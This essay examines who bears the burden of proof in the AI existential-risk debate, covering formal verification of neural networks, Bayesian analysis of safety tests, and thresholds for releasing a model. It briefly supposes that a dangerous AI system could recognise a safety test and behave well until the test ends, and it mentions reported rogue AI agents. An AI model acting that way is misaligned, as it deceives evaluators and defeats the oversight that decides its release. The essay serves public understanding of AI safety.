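# The Demand for a Proof of AI Safety: Who Bears the Burden, and What Can Be Proved About AI Systems

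## What a demand for proof of AI safety asks for

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the public argument about it concerns the worst case, in which a system more capable than humans escapes its makers' control and kills everyone. Researchers call this an existential risk and disagree widely about its size. When someone says the danger is small, others often demand proof that AI systems are safe. Those who think the danger is small can likewise demand proof that it exists, but nobody has met either demand.

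The argument intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, then put the probability of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable".

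In the same month Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, but replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He grants that the dangers of AI are real and suggests that "doomerism" may make matters worse. He also argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what comes from observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has outdone the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human ability.

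Neither argument proves what its author's side needs. Even if Pinker is right that there are limits to what an AI system can do, some system within those limits could still be dangerous. Alexander's argument, if right, shows that very capable systems are coming but not what they will do. Some participants acknowledge that they lack proof. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, but he claims no precision and says that several of the most basic debates remain open. On the sceptical side, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell wrote "I can't prove it" about her belief that general intelligence comes bundled with humanlike shortcomings. The blog post *Taking AI risks seriously* criticises her for that line.

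### Three things "proof" can mean

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion. Anyone who accepts the assumptions and checks the steps must accept the conclusion. The conclusion holds without exception, but only for what the assumptions describe, and real things differ from their descriptions.

*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from computer memory. Suppose somebody proves, from the circuit diagram and the theory of transistors, that no program can alter memory cell 2. An attacker can still alter it with a technique known as rowhammer, which changes the neighboring cells 1 and 3 repeatedly at high speed until the electromagnetic disturbance changes cell 2. The derivation contains no mistake, but the theory describes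 ideal transistors, and the real ones behave differently.

A statistical bound is weaker than a proof. It limits how often something goes wrong, with a stated level of confidence. For example, a drug manufacturer tests whether a new pill causes liver failure by giving it to, say, 3,000 volunteers and counting the cases, not by deriving the answer from the laws of chemistry. If no volunteer suffers liver failure, the true rate *p* may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no case among 3,000 people is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, up to 10,000 could suffer liver failure without exceeding that bound. The bound also applies only to people like the volunteers. A trial without pregnant women puts no bound on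 harm to their children, which is the kind of harm the sedative thalidomide caused.

The regulator therefore considers other evidence besides the bound, including animal studies, what chemists know about similar molecules, how bad the disease is, and the plan for monitoring patients once the drug is on sale. Together, these give the regulator strong enough evidence to act on, but not certainty, and often not a single number. Most things that people call safe are safe in this sense, sometimes with a statistical bound as well. This is true even of bridges, because engineers derive how much load a design will carry from measured figures for steel, soil and traffic.

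Counting past cases doesn't help when the feared event can happen only once. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* retells the best-known example. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether such reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it, and found that they could not. The first test went ahead three years later. The article recommends the same discipline for AI. That seems right but limited, because Bethe could calculate from nuclear physics, and nobody has equations of that quality for how a future AI system will behave. Irving's 50 per cent and any sceptic's "practically zero" are therefore both judgements.

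People worried about AI mostly don't ask for a mathematical derivation of safety. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, complains that those who see nothing to worry about have no method for demonstrably controlling even current general-purpose systems, let alone guarantees for systems smarter than humans. But the standard he sets for them is "very strong evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as alarmed as anyone in the debate, answer the question in their page's title with "No." They think a literal proof is probably impossible even in principle, and they approve of society taking justified risks, but they argue that building superintelligence with present knowledge goes wrong by default. Some other researchers do want derivations, at least for the hardware and software around AI systems. But sceptics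 who point out that nothing in life comes with a mathematical proof are objecting to a demand that Bengio, Yudkowsky and Soares don't make.

### Three positions that get called dismissal

The phrase "dismissing the risk" is also imprecise. Some people think the risk is negligible. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate in which LeCun and Mitchell argued the sceptical side, notes that Mitchell rejected any existential risk in the foreseeable future, while LeCun suggested that there was none because people will solve the problem. The commentary compares this to fires, which tend not to spread through cities because of fire departments, though it would be odd to say that cities therefore have no fire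 risk. A comment under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* points out that LeCun has also made the stronger claim that AI systems would take over only if somebody designed them to.

Others hold that nobody has shown the risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's version of this argument premise by premise. He argues that claims without testable hypotheses are not science, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that the doom stories contradict themselves, because they describe a machine able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following makes it go wrong. He concludes that the arguments for existential risk are unfounded speculation. But this conclusion is about the arguments, and AI could be dangerous even if all his premises are true and every argument for the risk is bad.

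Each camp finds it hard to establish what the other is arguing. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they would like to engage with their critics but can find no standard argument to respond to. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publication develops the sceptical position rigorously, so it has to reconstruct the arguments from popular media.

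The mildest position is that the risk is real but manageable. Pinker holds this position, at least for dangers short of extinction. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item about his letter, he thinks the extinction risk is exaggerated but takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a similar position. It is skeptical that AI systems act on motives of their own, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

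"The risk is negligible" is a positive claim about safety. It asserts that the probability of catastrophe is low, which is as much a statement about the world as the assertion that it is high. "The risk is manageable" contains a positive claim as well, though about the safeguards: that they work, and that companies will use them. "Nobody has shown the risk" contains none. A person can hold it and have no idea whether AI is safe. (Whether the people who make the positive claims must then support them is itself in dispute.)

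In practice, writers shift from one position to another. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) does so within two paragraphs. It says that experts have reached no consensus on extinction scenarios, which is a point about what people have shown. It then cites technical analyses that treat extinction as more or less implausible, which is a claim that the risk is tiny. Finally, it attributes recent incidents with rogue AI agents to flaws that known security practices can fix. Evidence for any one of these claims would neither support nor undermine the other two.

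Expertise does not settle the matter either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Sceptics may be less concerned because they haven't read about AI safety, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

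### Neural networks, and why nobody can look up what they will do

The systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation made of many copies of one small step, called a neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a fixed number called the bias, and in a common design replaces a negative total with zero. For example, a neuron with inputs *x* and *y*, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5 computes max(0, 2*x* − *y* + 0.5). Inputs of 3 and 1 give 5.5, and inputs of 1 and 3 give 0. Each layer of neurons passes its outputs to the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

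A language model is a neural network that takes in text, converted to numbers, and outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Ordinary software picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

A training program sets the parameters, which start out random. It gives the network a passage, compares the network's probabilities with the word that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. Later rounds of training shift the parameters towards answers that people or other programs rate highly. Engineers, in Bengio's words, "do not directly design the AI's behavior, only how it learns".

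Proving a safety property is much harder for a trained model than for a program written by hand. Suppose a bank's transfer program has a line that refuses any transfer larger than the balance. To prove that customers cannot overdraw, someone can find that line and show that every transfer passes through it. A language model that usually refuses requests for bomb recipes has no such line. Training has spread its tendency to refuse across billions of numbers, none of which anyone wrote for that purpose.

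Anyone who has the network's parameters has an exact and complete description of it and can run it on any input, but they don't have a description short enough to reason about. They also can't try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, the number of possible prompts 1,000 pieces long is 1 followed by 5,000 zeros, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

### Formal verification

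Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, called a specification, in every case the specification covers. The proof can do this without checking each case individually. For the neuron above, a specification might require the output to be at most 3 whenever *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1. This covers infinitely many inputs, but a single argument applies to all of them. Since 2*x* is at most 2, −*y* is at most 0, and the bias is 0.5, the output never exceeds 2.5.

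A verifier is a program that does such checking. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question a user asks. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. A useful verifier can be sound but incomplete. Suppose a verifier works out an upper limit for each term separately, as in the sum above, and a user asks whether *x* − *x* can exceed 0.5 when *x* lies between 0 and 1. The limits are 1 for the first term and 0 for the second, which add up to 1, so the verifier has to answer "don't know", even though *x* − *x* is always 0.

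Soundness and completeness also have no bearing on whether the specification is right. "The output is at most 3" is a specification, but "the system is safe" becomes one only when somebody writes down exactly which outcomes count as unsafe and in what surroundings. Nobody has managed to do this for general-purpose AI.

No one has proved that any frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is safe in general. The developers' statements and actions hardly suggest that they think otherwise. The Korea Times noted that Anthropic conceded in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that OpenAI withheld its latest model over safety concerns. Since neither side has a proof, the remaining dispute is over who should have to show what, and how much anyone can show.

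## Whether those who call the risk small must support that claim

In an argument, the burden of proof falls on whoever asserts something. Someone who says that a bridge will collapse has to give reasons, and so does someone who says that it will stand. Whoever gives none loses the point. A person who says only "I don't know" has no burden, because they haven't claimed anything.

People also use "burden of proof" for the separate question of who loses if everybody stays silent. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) analyses an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M to keep his money. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If nobody speaks, B gets his way, so the burden is on A. B only has to keep M in doubt and doesn't have to show that the property is a bad investment.

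A carries this burden until the end, but the duty to respond shifts between A and B. Suppose A cites a town planner who expects property values to rise, and B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law. A now has to respond. If he says that many other experts agree, B has to respond to that. Lawyers distinguish these duties. The burden of persuasion stays with one side throughout a trial, but the burden of production, the duty to offer evidence on a particular point, can shift.

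Wigmore's example helps explain why both sides of the AI debate can sincerely think that the burden is on the other. Suppose M is a legislature that will leave AI companies alone unless someone persuades it to act. Then the people who fear AI are in A's position. If M is a regulator that must approve each model before release, the companies are in A's position. The facts about AI are the same in both cases, and only M's default differs. (Which default M ought to have depends largely on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and that is a separate matter from what M should believe.)

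Courts have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, so the law fixes in advance who must prove what, and how strongly. The standard is usually a preponderance of the evidence in civil cases and proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, argue that ordinary discussion often aims only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief. That requires no threshold. A juror who thinks the defendant is 60 per cent likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, but she need not believe that he is innocent. Similarly, someone could decide that the case for AI catastrophe falls short of proof and still think that catastrophe is fairly likely.

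### The argument from ignorance in both directions

To conclude that AI is safe because nobody has proved it dangerous, or dangerous because nobody has proved it safe, is to argue from ignorance. Logic textbooks have treated such arguments as fallacies since John Locke, although scientists often draw conclusions from negative results.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the hopeless argument "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects", which is reasonable if researchers have run proper trials. "Not proved dangerous, so safe" looks like the drug argument, and "not proved safe, so dangerous" looks like the ghost argument. This resemblance favours sceptics of AI risk, but it doesn't settle the matter.

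An argument from missing evidence can be good, even if it has the same form as the one about ghosts. Its strength depends on how likely the evidence would have been to turn up if it existed. Suppose you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and she answers that he hasn't said he isn't. That tells you almost nothing if nobody has replied to her invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. Similarly, if a train timetable doesn't list Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop.

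The records on AI are far from complete. Nobody has a method that would probably have produced a proof of danger by now if AI were dangerous, or a proof of safety if it were safe. So it is a weak argument to infer safety from the lack of a proof of danger, or danger from the lack of a proof of safety. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, likewise describe the textbook fallacies as weak inductive arguments rather than invalid ones.

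Ordinary people seem to judge such arguments in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues about topics such as privatising public transport, and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Arguments from positive evidence averaged 4.53 and arguments from negative evidence 4.27. The reliability of the source mattered far more, with averages of 5.58 for good sources and 3.21 for poor ones. In a second experiment, some of the 72 participants judged whether a book was on a library shelf from what the catalogue did or did not contain. They rated the inference with the ghost argument's form 6.16 and the one with the drug argument's form 4.0. These ratings show only how persuasive people find an argument. Working out how persuasive it ought to be takes some arithmetic, which comes after the two sides' cases.

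### The case for a burden on those who dismiss the risk

"The risk is small" is a positive claim, so whoever makes it must give reasons for it. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, the businessman Stephen Messer (2026) says flatly that the death of humanity "is not coming" and that everyone telling that story is selling something. The second claim does not support the first. Even if everyone who warns about AI has a product or a book to sell, that is a reason to ignore their word, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

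The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) claims much less than Messer. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he denies that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, but says that many of its other risks are real. He must give reasons for thinking that it won't happen in about four years. Reasons for thinking that it won't happen at all, which Messer must give, are much harder to find.

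The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a different reason for putting the burden on sceptics. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he says that makers of AI must show that it is safe, as makers of any other product must, and adds in a parenthesis that these makers are frequently the sceptics. This argument applies to sceptics only if they make AI, because a duty that comes from selling a product falls on AI companies, whatever their staff believe. A psychology professor who thinks the danger is exaggerated would have to support his view only because he asserted it.

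Yampolskiy also sets a standard that nobody could meet. He wants a system to be safe however capable it is, whatever it learns, and wherever and for however long people use it. He compares this to proving that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, which he calls impractical, and concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". That fallback is worthless as a standard, because a system with a one-in-a-million chance of behaving safely would meet it. He offers nothing in between that a developer could aim for.

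He is more careful about what the evidence shows. He considers it denialism to deny the risks of existing systems, but he counts doubt about superintelligence as scepticism, because the evidence there is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. This is a large concession, since the argument about extinction is mostly about superintelligence.

A better case comes from the argument between Scott Alexander and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses or coal-powered factories had much idea what would follow. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than all the ways things might hold together, so people who think about the future long enough tend to become pessimistic. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which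 every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He therefore considers existential risk "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

Alexander replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, also in 2023 (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The safe uncertainty fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody has any idea how it could go, it will be fine. Alexander looks for a version of Cowen's argument that avoids the fallacy and tests each candidate by imagining that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

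Perhaps Cowen means that things rarely kill all of humanity, so the chance is tiny until someone gives strong evidence. That argument needs a record of similar cases, but there is none for the arrival of an alien starship, and for AI there are too many to choose from. People have made about a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander counters that our ancestors produced a more intelligent successor species about a dozen times, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. A palaeontologist might well object to that second count, but the answer still depends on which comparison is chosen, and that choice needs an argument.

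Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, and so is 1 per cent likely. By that reasoning, the starship is also safe. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, or long dead, or they might want to buy uranium, and killing us is only one more possibility on the list. But the estimate depends on how the list is written. If it has separate entries for death by plague, by bombardment and by a careless landing, the estimated risk rises, even though nobody has learned anything new about the aliens.

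Finally, Cowen might mean that a scenario counts as having zero probability until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was no evidence that it didn't spread either, but these doctors assumed it didn't and saw no need to support that assumption.

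This criticism is only partly fair to Cowen. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. His answer, which Alexander doesn't quote, is that we can't stay on the ground. He argues that the stable period most living Americans grew up in is ending anyway, that other countries will build AI if America waits, and that AI may help with other existential risks. He also supports research on making AI do what people want, and has paid for some of it. His argument is about what to do when every option is uncertain. It doesn't depend on the risk being small, and it isn't an instance of the fallacy.

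Cowen's word "distant", however, implies that the risk is low, and that claim needs support. If nobody can foresee the future, nobody can foresee that extinction is unlikely. Nor does the improbability of each specific scenario show that extinction is unlikely. There could be a hundred scenarios, each with a probability of 1 per cent, and everyone could die in sixty of them, which would make the total risk 60 per cent. Cowen can keep either his agnosticism or his low estimate, but he can't derive the low estimate from the agnosticism.

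Alexander's rule for total uncertainty has the same problem as the list of aliens. He says that if you have no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it 50 per cent. But a person with no idea what AI will do could divide the future into "it kills everyone" and "it doesn't", and give extinction 50 per cent, or into "it kills everyone", "it takes control but leaves people alive" and "neither", and give it 33. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, where his figure at the time was 33 per cent and came, he says, from thinking about the question a lot. That seems right. Ignorance doesn't yield a low or a high number, so anybody who has a number must have got it from somewhere else.

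### The case for a burden on those who predict catastrophe

Sceptics can accept all of that and still defend a low estimate on the grounds that the claim of catastrophe is very unusual. They start from a low prior. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering the particular evidence for it. A claim with a prior of one in a thousand needs much better evidence than a claim with a prior of one in three, which is what the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means.

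Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives one reason for a low prior. In living memory, people have expected nuclear war, pollution, resource exhaustion, overpopulation and global warming to end civilisation, and none has. The article grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged separately. But it says such ideas spread in similar ways whether or not they are plausible. If so, the fact that many people fear AI is weak evidence that the fear is justified.

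The record's value as evidence depends on what was predicted. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, no one would be alive to record it, so any list of extinction predictions will show no successes. The failed predictions of mass starvation and social collapse are more informative, because those disasters would have left many survivors to record them.

Alexander also argues from a track record, in this case Pinker's own. His open letter to Pinker lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker, as Alexander reads him, doubted that language models would get much more intelligent, and each time the next models did. According to IT之家, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable they would become. So predictions of doom and predictions that AI will stall both have a bad record, but neither record helps much in judging a claim about what very capable systems will do.

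Another reason for a low prior is that a disaster would require many steps. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, who says that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and that a failure at any step prevents the disaster. This is true, but the probability of disaster depends on how likely each step is. If each of five steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the steps before, the chance that all five happen is about 3 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it is about 33 per cent.

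More than one sequence of events may also lead to disaster. The forum post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* says that optimists imagine one or two scenarios, find them improbable and stop, although AI could go badly wrong in countless ways. If ten independent sequences each had a 3 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 26 per cent. Shermer's point is a reason to give each sequence a lower probability, and the post's is a reason to count more sequences, but neither establishes the total risk.

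The same post tries to reverse the slogan by listing five "axioms": AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to give AI human values, resources are finite, and nobody could stop an AI system more intelligent than humans. Its author concludes from these that danger is the ordinary claim and safety the extreme one. A commenter answers that every rational person thinks their conclusion follows naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody would ever regard their own claim as extraordinary. The commenter also thinks the axioms are suspect. For example, AI could keep improving and still never surpass humans. Anyone who makes the post's argument therefore has to support each of the five axioms.

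Sceptics also complain that the worriers have never produced a tested model. Andreessen makes this complaint in general terms, and Cowen makes it more specifically. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023) includes a description of the interview, which says that the worriers "need to make a more convincing case" and are too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. The forum thread *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him at more length. He says that anyone can look at the models of COVID and climate change, decide whether they like them and see how they do against data, but that about twenty years of serious discussion of extinction by AI have produced no model.

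Cowen also asked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high. According to *Where's the foom?*, people replied with three papers, including one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith breaks the disaster into steps, estimates the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplies them. This is a model in that readers can see its assumptions and put in their own numbers. But the inputs are judgements, and there is no weekly count of cases to compare it with, as there is for a COVID model. So Cowen is right that nobody has tested a model, but he overstates things if he means that nobody has written one down. Those who put the risk at one in a thousand have no tested model either.

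More recently, Cowen has asked people who worry about AI for predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that they have already made some, and mostly advised buying. People worried about AI told him to buy Nvidia, and some of them recommend betting on a rapid rise in the stock market. They believe that AI will become enormously capable and that this has some chance of killing everyone, but only the first belief matters much to an investor. This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't give Cowen what he wanted. Profits on Nvidia shares support the claim that AI is advancing quickly. No investment pays out if everyone dies, so market prices can't show who is right about that risk.

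The remaining objection is that the probabilities themselves are unreliable. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases, as they could a forecast of rain. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and argues that questions which look more than a decade ahead and depend on several assumptions are unknowable, not just hard to answer. It recommends concentrating on near-term harms instead. But anyone who sets the problem aside because its probability is unknowable is treating that probability as low without knowing that it is. Cowen does the same when he calls the risk a "distant possibility."

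The severity of an outcome also reveals little about its probability, as Homeland Security News Wire observes. It adds that once extinction is on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other side looks acceptable. Yampolskiy reasons this way when he multiplies "even a tiniest probability" by the infinite value of the universe. By that logic, a sceptic would have to show that the risk is exactly zero, which nobody can show about any risk.

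### Stating probabilities instead

If both sides need reasons, it isn't clear what the dispute over the burden would decide. A sceptic and a worrier could agree that the burden is on the worrier and still not know how likely catastrophe is, or even whether they disagree about it. Alexander wants Cowen to give a figure. He complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33 per cent, 5 to 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, and that the vagueness lets Cowen avoid both the charge of arrogance and the work of defending a number.

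Cowen would presumably say that giving a figure only adds to what he calls the "illusion of predictability". This objection has some merit. Alexander's figure was 33 per cent in 2023, and IT之家 reports that it was 20 per cent by June 2026. People should change their minds when they learn things, but an outsider could not determine from any data whether the old figure or the new one was better. Pinker (2026) pokes fun at the range in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointing out that it makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

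Still, a rough number or range is more useful than an adjective. If a sceptic says "somewhere below 2 per cent, because I think companies will notice dangerous behaviour early" and a worrier says "20 per cent, mostly because I think they won't", they can see where they disagree and look for evidence about whether companies do notice such behaviour early. Both still have to support their estimates.

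### What a missing proof and a passed test do to a probability

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Write *D* for "the system is dangerous", *S* for "the system is safe" and *E* for the evidence. Then

P(*D* given *E*) = P(*E* given *D*) × P(*D*) / [P(*E* given *D*) × P(*D*) + P(*E* given *S*) × P(*S*)]

How much a piece of evidence changes the probability that a system is dangerous depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. If the evidence is equally likely in both cases, the probability stays the same.

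Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, so the prior probability that any given one is dangerous is 10 per cent. None of the 100 has a correct proof of safety, because it isn't safe. But with present methods, hardly any of the 900 safe systems has one either. If 1 per cent of them do, 891 safe systems have no proof. Learning that a particular system has not been proved safe therefore raises the probability that it is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 100 out of 991, or 10.1 per cent, which makes the missing proof very weak evidence of danger.

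The sceptic's argument from the lack of a proof of danger is no stronger. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and that each dangerous system has a 5 per cent chance of having been proved dangerous by now. Then about 95 dangerous systems and all 900 safe ones lack such a proof, so the lack of one lowers the probability that a system is dangerous only from 10 per cent to about 9.5.

A missing proof would be stronger evidence of danger if proofs of safety became routine. If 90 per cent of safe systems came with one, only 90 safe systems would lack it, along with the 100 dangerous ones, so a system without a proof would have a 53 per cent probability of being dangerous.

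A test result can change the probability that a system is dangerous much more than the absence of a proof can. Suppose that 20 per cent of dangerous systems pass a certain test, and 95 per cent of safe ones do. If 100 of the thousand systems are dangerous and 900 are safe, 20 dangerous and 855 safe ones pass. The probability that a system that passes is dangerous is therefore 20 in 875, or about 2.3 per cent. Among those that fail, 80 are dangerous and 45 are safe, so a failure raises the probability to 64 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

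| Probability of danger beforehand | After learning that nobody has proved it safe | After a passed test | After a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 33% | 33.2% | 9.4% | 89% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 17% | 94% |

People with different priors still disagree after the test, but their estimates move in the same direction. Hahn and colleagues show that, at a prior of 50 per cent, failing a test is stronger evidence of danger than passing it is of safety if the test clears safe things more reliably than it catches dangerous ones. They say many clinical tests are like this.

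The figure of 2.3 per cent depends on the 20 per cent, and nobody has that number for a future AI system. A drug company can estimate how often a trial misses a toxic drug because there have been many toxic drugs. To measure how often a safety test misses an AI system that would kill everyone, someone would need to run the test on many such systems.

The calculation also assumes that a system behaves in the test as it does afterwards. If a dangerous system can recognise the test and behave well until it's over, it may pass as often as a safe one, and then a pass leaves the probability at 10 per cent. The same happens if the test doesn't measure the right behaviour, or if developers change the system after it passes.

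Some popular reassurances rely on evidence we would see whether or not future machines were dangerous. Yampolskiy's paper repeats a remark, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell collected from AI researchers, that machines have never killed millions of humans, so by induction they never will. Past machines couldn't have killed millions of people on their own initiative even if a future one can, so their clean record is little evidence about the future machine.

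Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. If a second test is as good as the first and misses dangerous systems independently of it, passing both lowers the probability that a system is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if the second test misses exactly the dangerous systems that the first one missed, and clears the same safe ones, the probability stays at 2.3 per cent, where the first test left it, and more tests of the same kind won't lower it.

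## How strong a showing of safety a decision needs

A company with a finished model must release it or hold it back, and a government must allow the release or forbid it, even if they are still unsure whether the model is safe. Each needs a standard of proof, which is the level of confidence in the model's safety that it requires before release. That standard depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model or to hold back a safe one.

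In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price borrows two examples from his fellow philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack victims, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. The doctor and the juror may be equally unsure of the facts, yet it can be right for the doctor to treat the patient and for the juror to acquit.

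### The simplest threshold

Suppose a successful release brings a benefit *B*, and a disaster would leave everyone worse off than a successful release by *L*. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the release is worth *B* − *pL* on average. Holding the model back is worth 0, so releasing it is better on average only if *p* is less than *B*/*L*.

With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 10,000, the threshold is a risk of 1 in 10,000. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that the model is safe should still hold it back, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 means an average loss of 10, and the benefit is only 1. Two people who put the risk at 1 per cent and 20 per cent would both hold it back.

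Holding back can also make things worse than they are now, for instance if an epidemic spreads that the model would have helped to stop. If the harm from holding back is *D*, the threshold rises to (*B* + *D*)/*L*. A harm of 9 raises it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a harm of 99 raises it to 1 in 100, where the sceptic and the worrier no longer agree.

Often the developer is choosing between releasing the model now and releasing it later. Suppose that a year's delay does 1 unit of harm, that the harm being risked is 10,000 units, and that safety research during the year would cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. The research would reduce the expected harm by 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 units, so the developer should wait. It should keep waiting as long as each further year cuts the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. If the research stalls while the risk is still 3 per cent, waiting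 gains nothing, and the choice is again between releasing the model and giving it up.

Price estimates that commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that anyone should accept from AI that threatens the species. But he doesn't count any benefits, and the threshold can't be set without counting them.

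His main claim is easier to defend. He says that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it, because people can accept a risk and still study it. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 10,000, and a study that costs 0.01 has a 1 in 10 chance of averting the disaster if one is coming. The study is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 1 in 100,000. At a risk of 1 in 50,000, it would be right both to release the model and to pay for the study.

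The standard objection to such reasoning, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, anybody can block anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price grants that the objection is reasonable and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that it hardly applies to AI, where experts' probabilities are far from tiny. That is an adequate reply to someone who wants to ignore the subject, but a regulator still has to choose which expert's probability to put into the formula.

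### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

The official figure for a risk can be badly wrong. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Price recounts that when the physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

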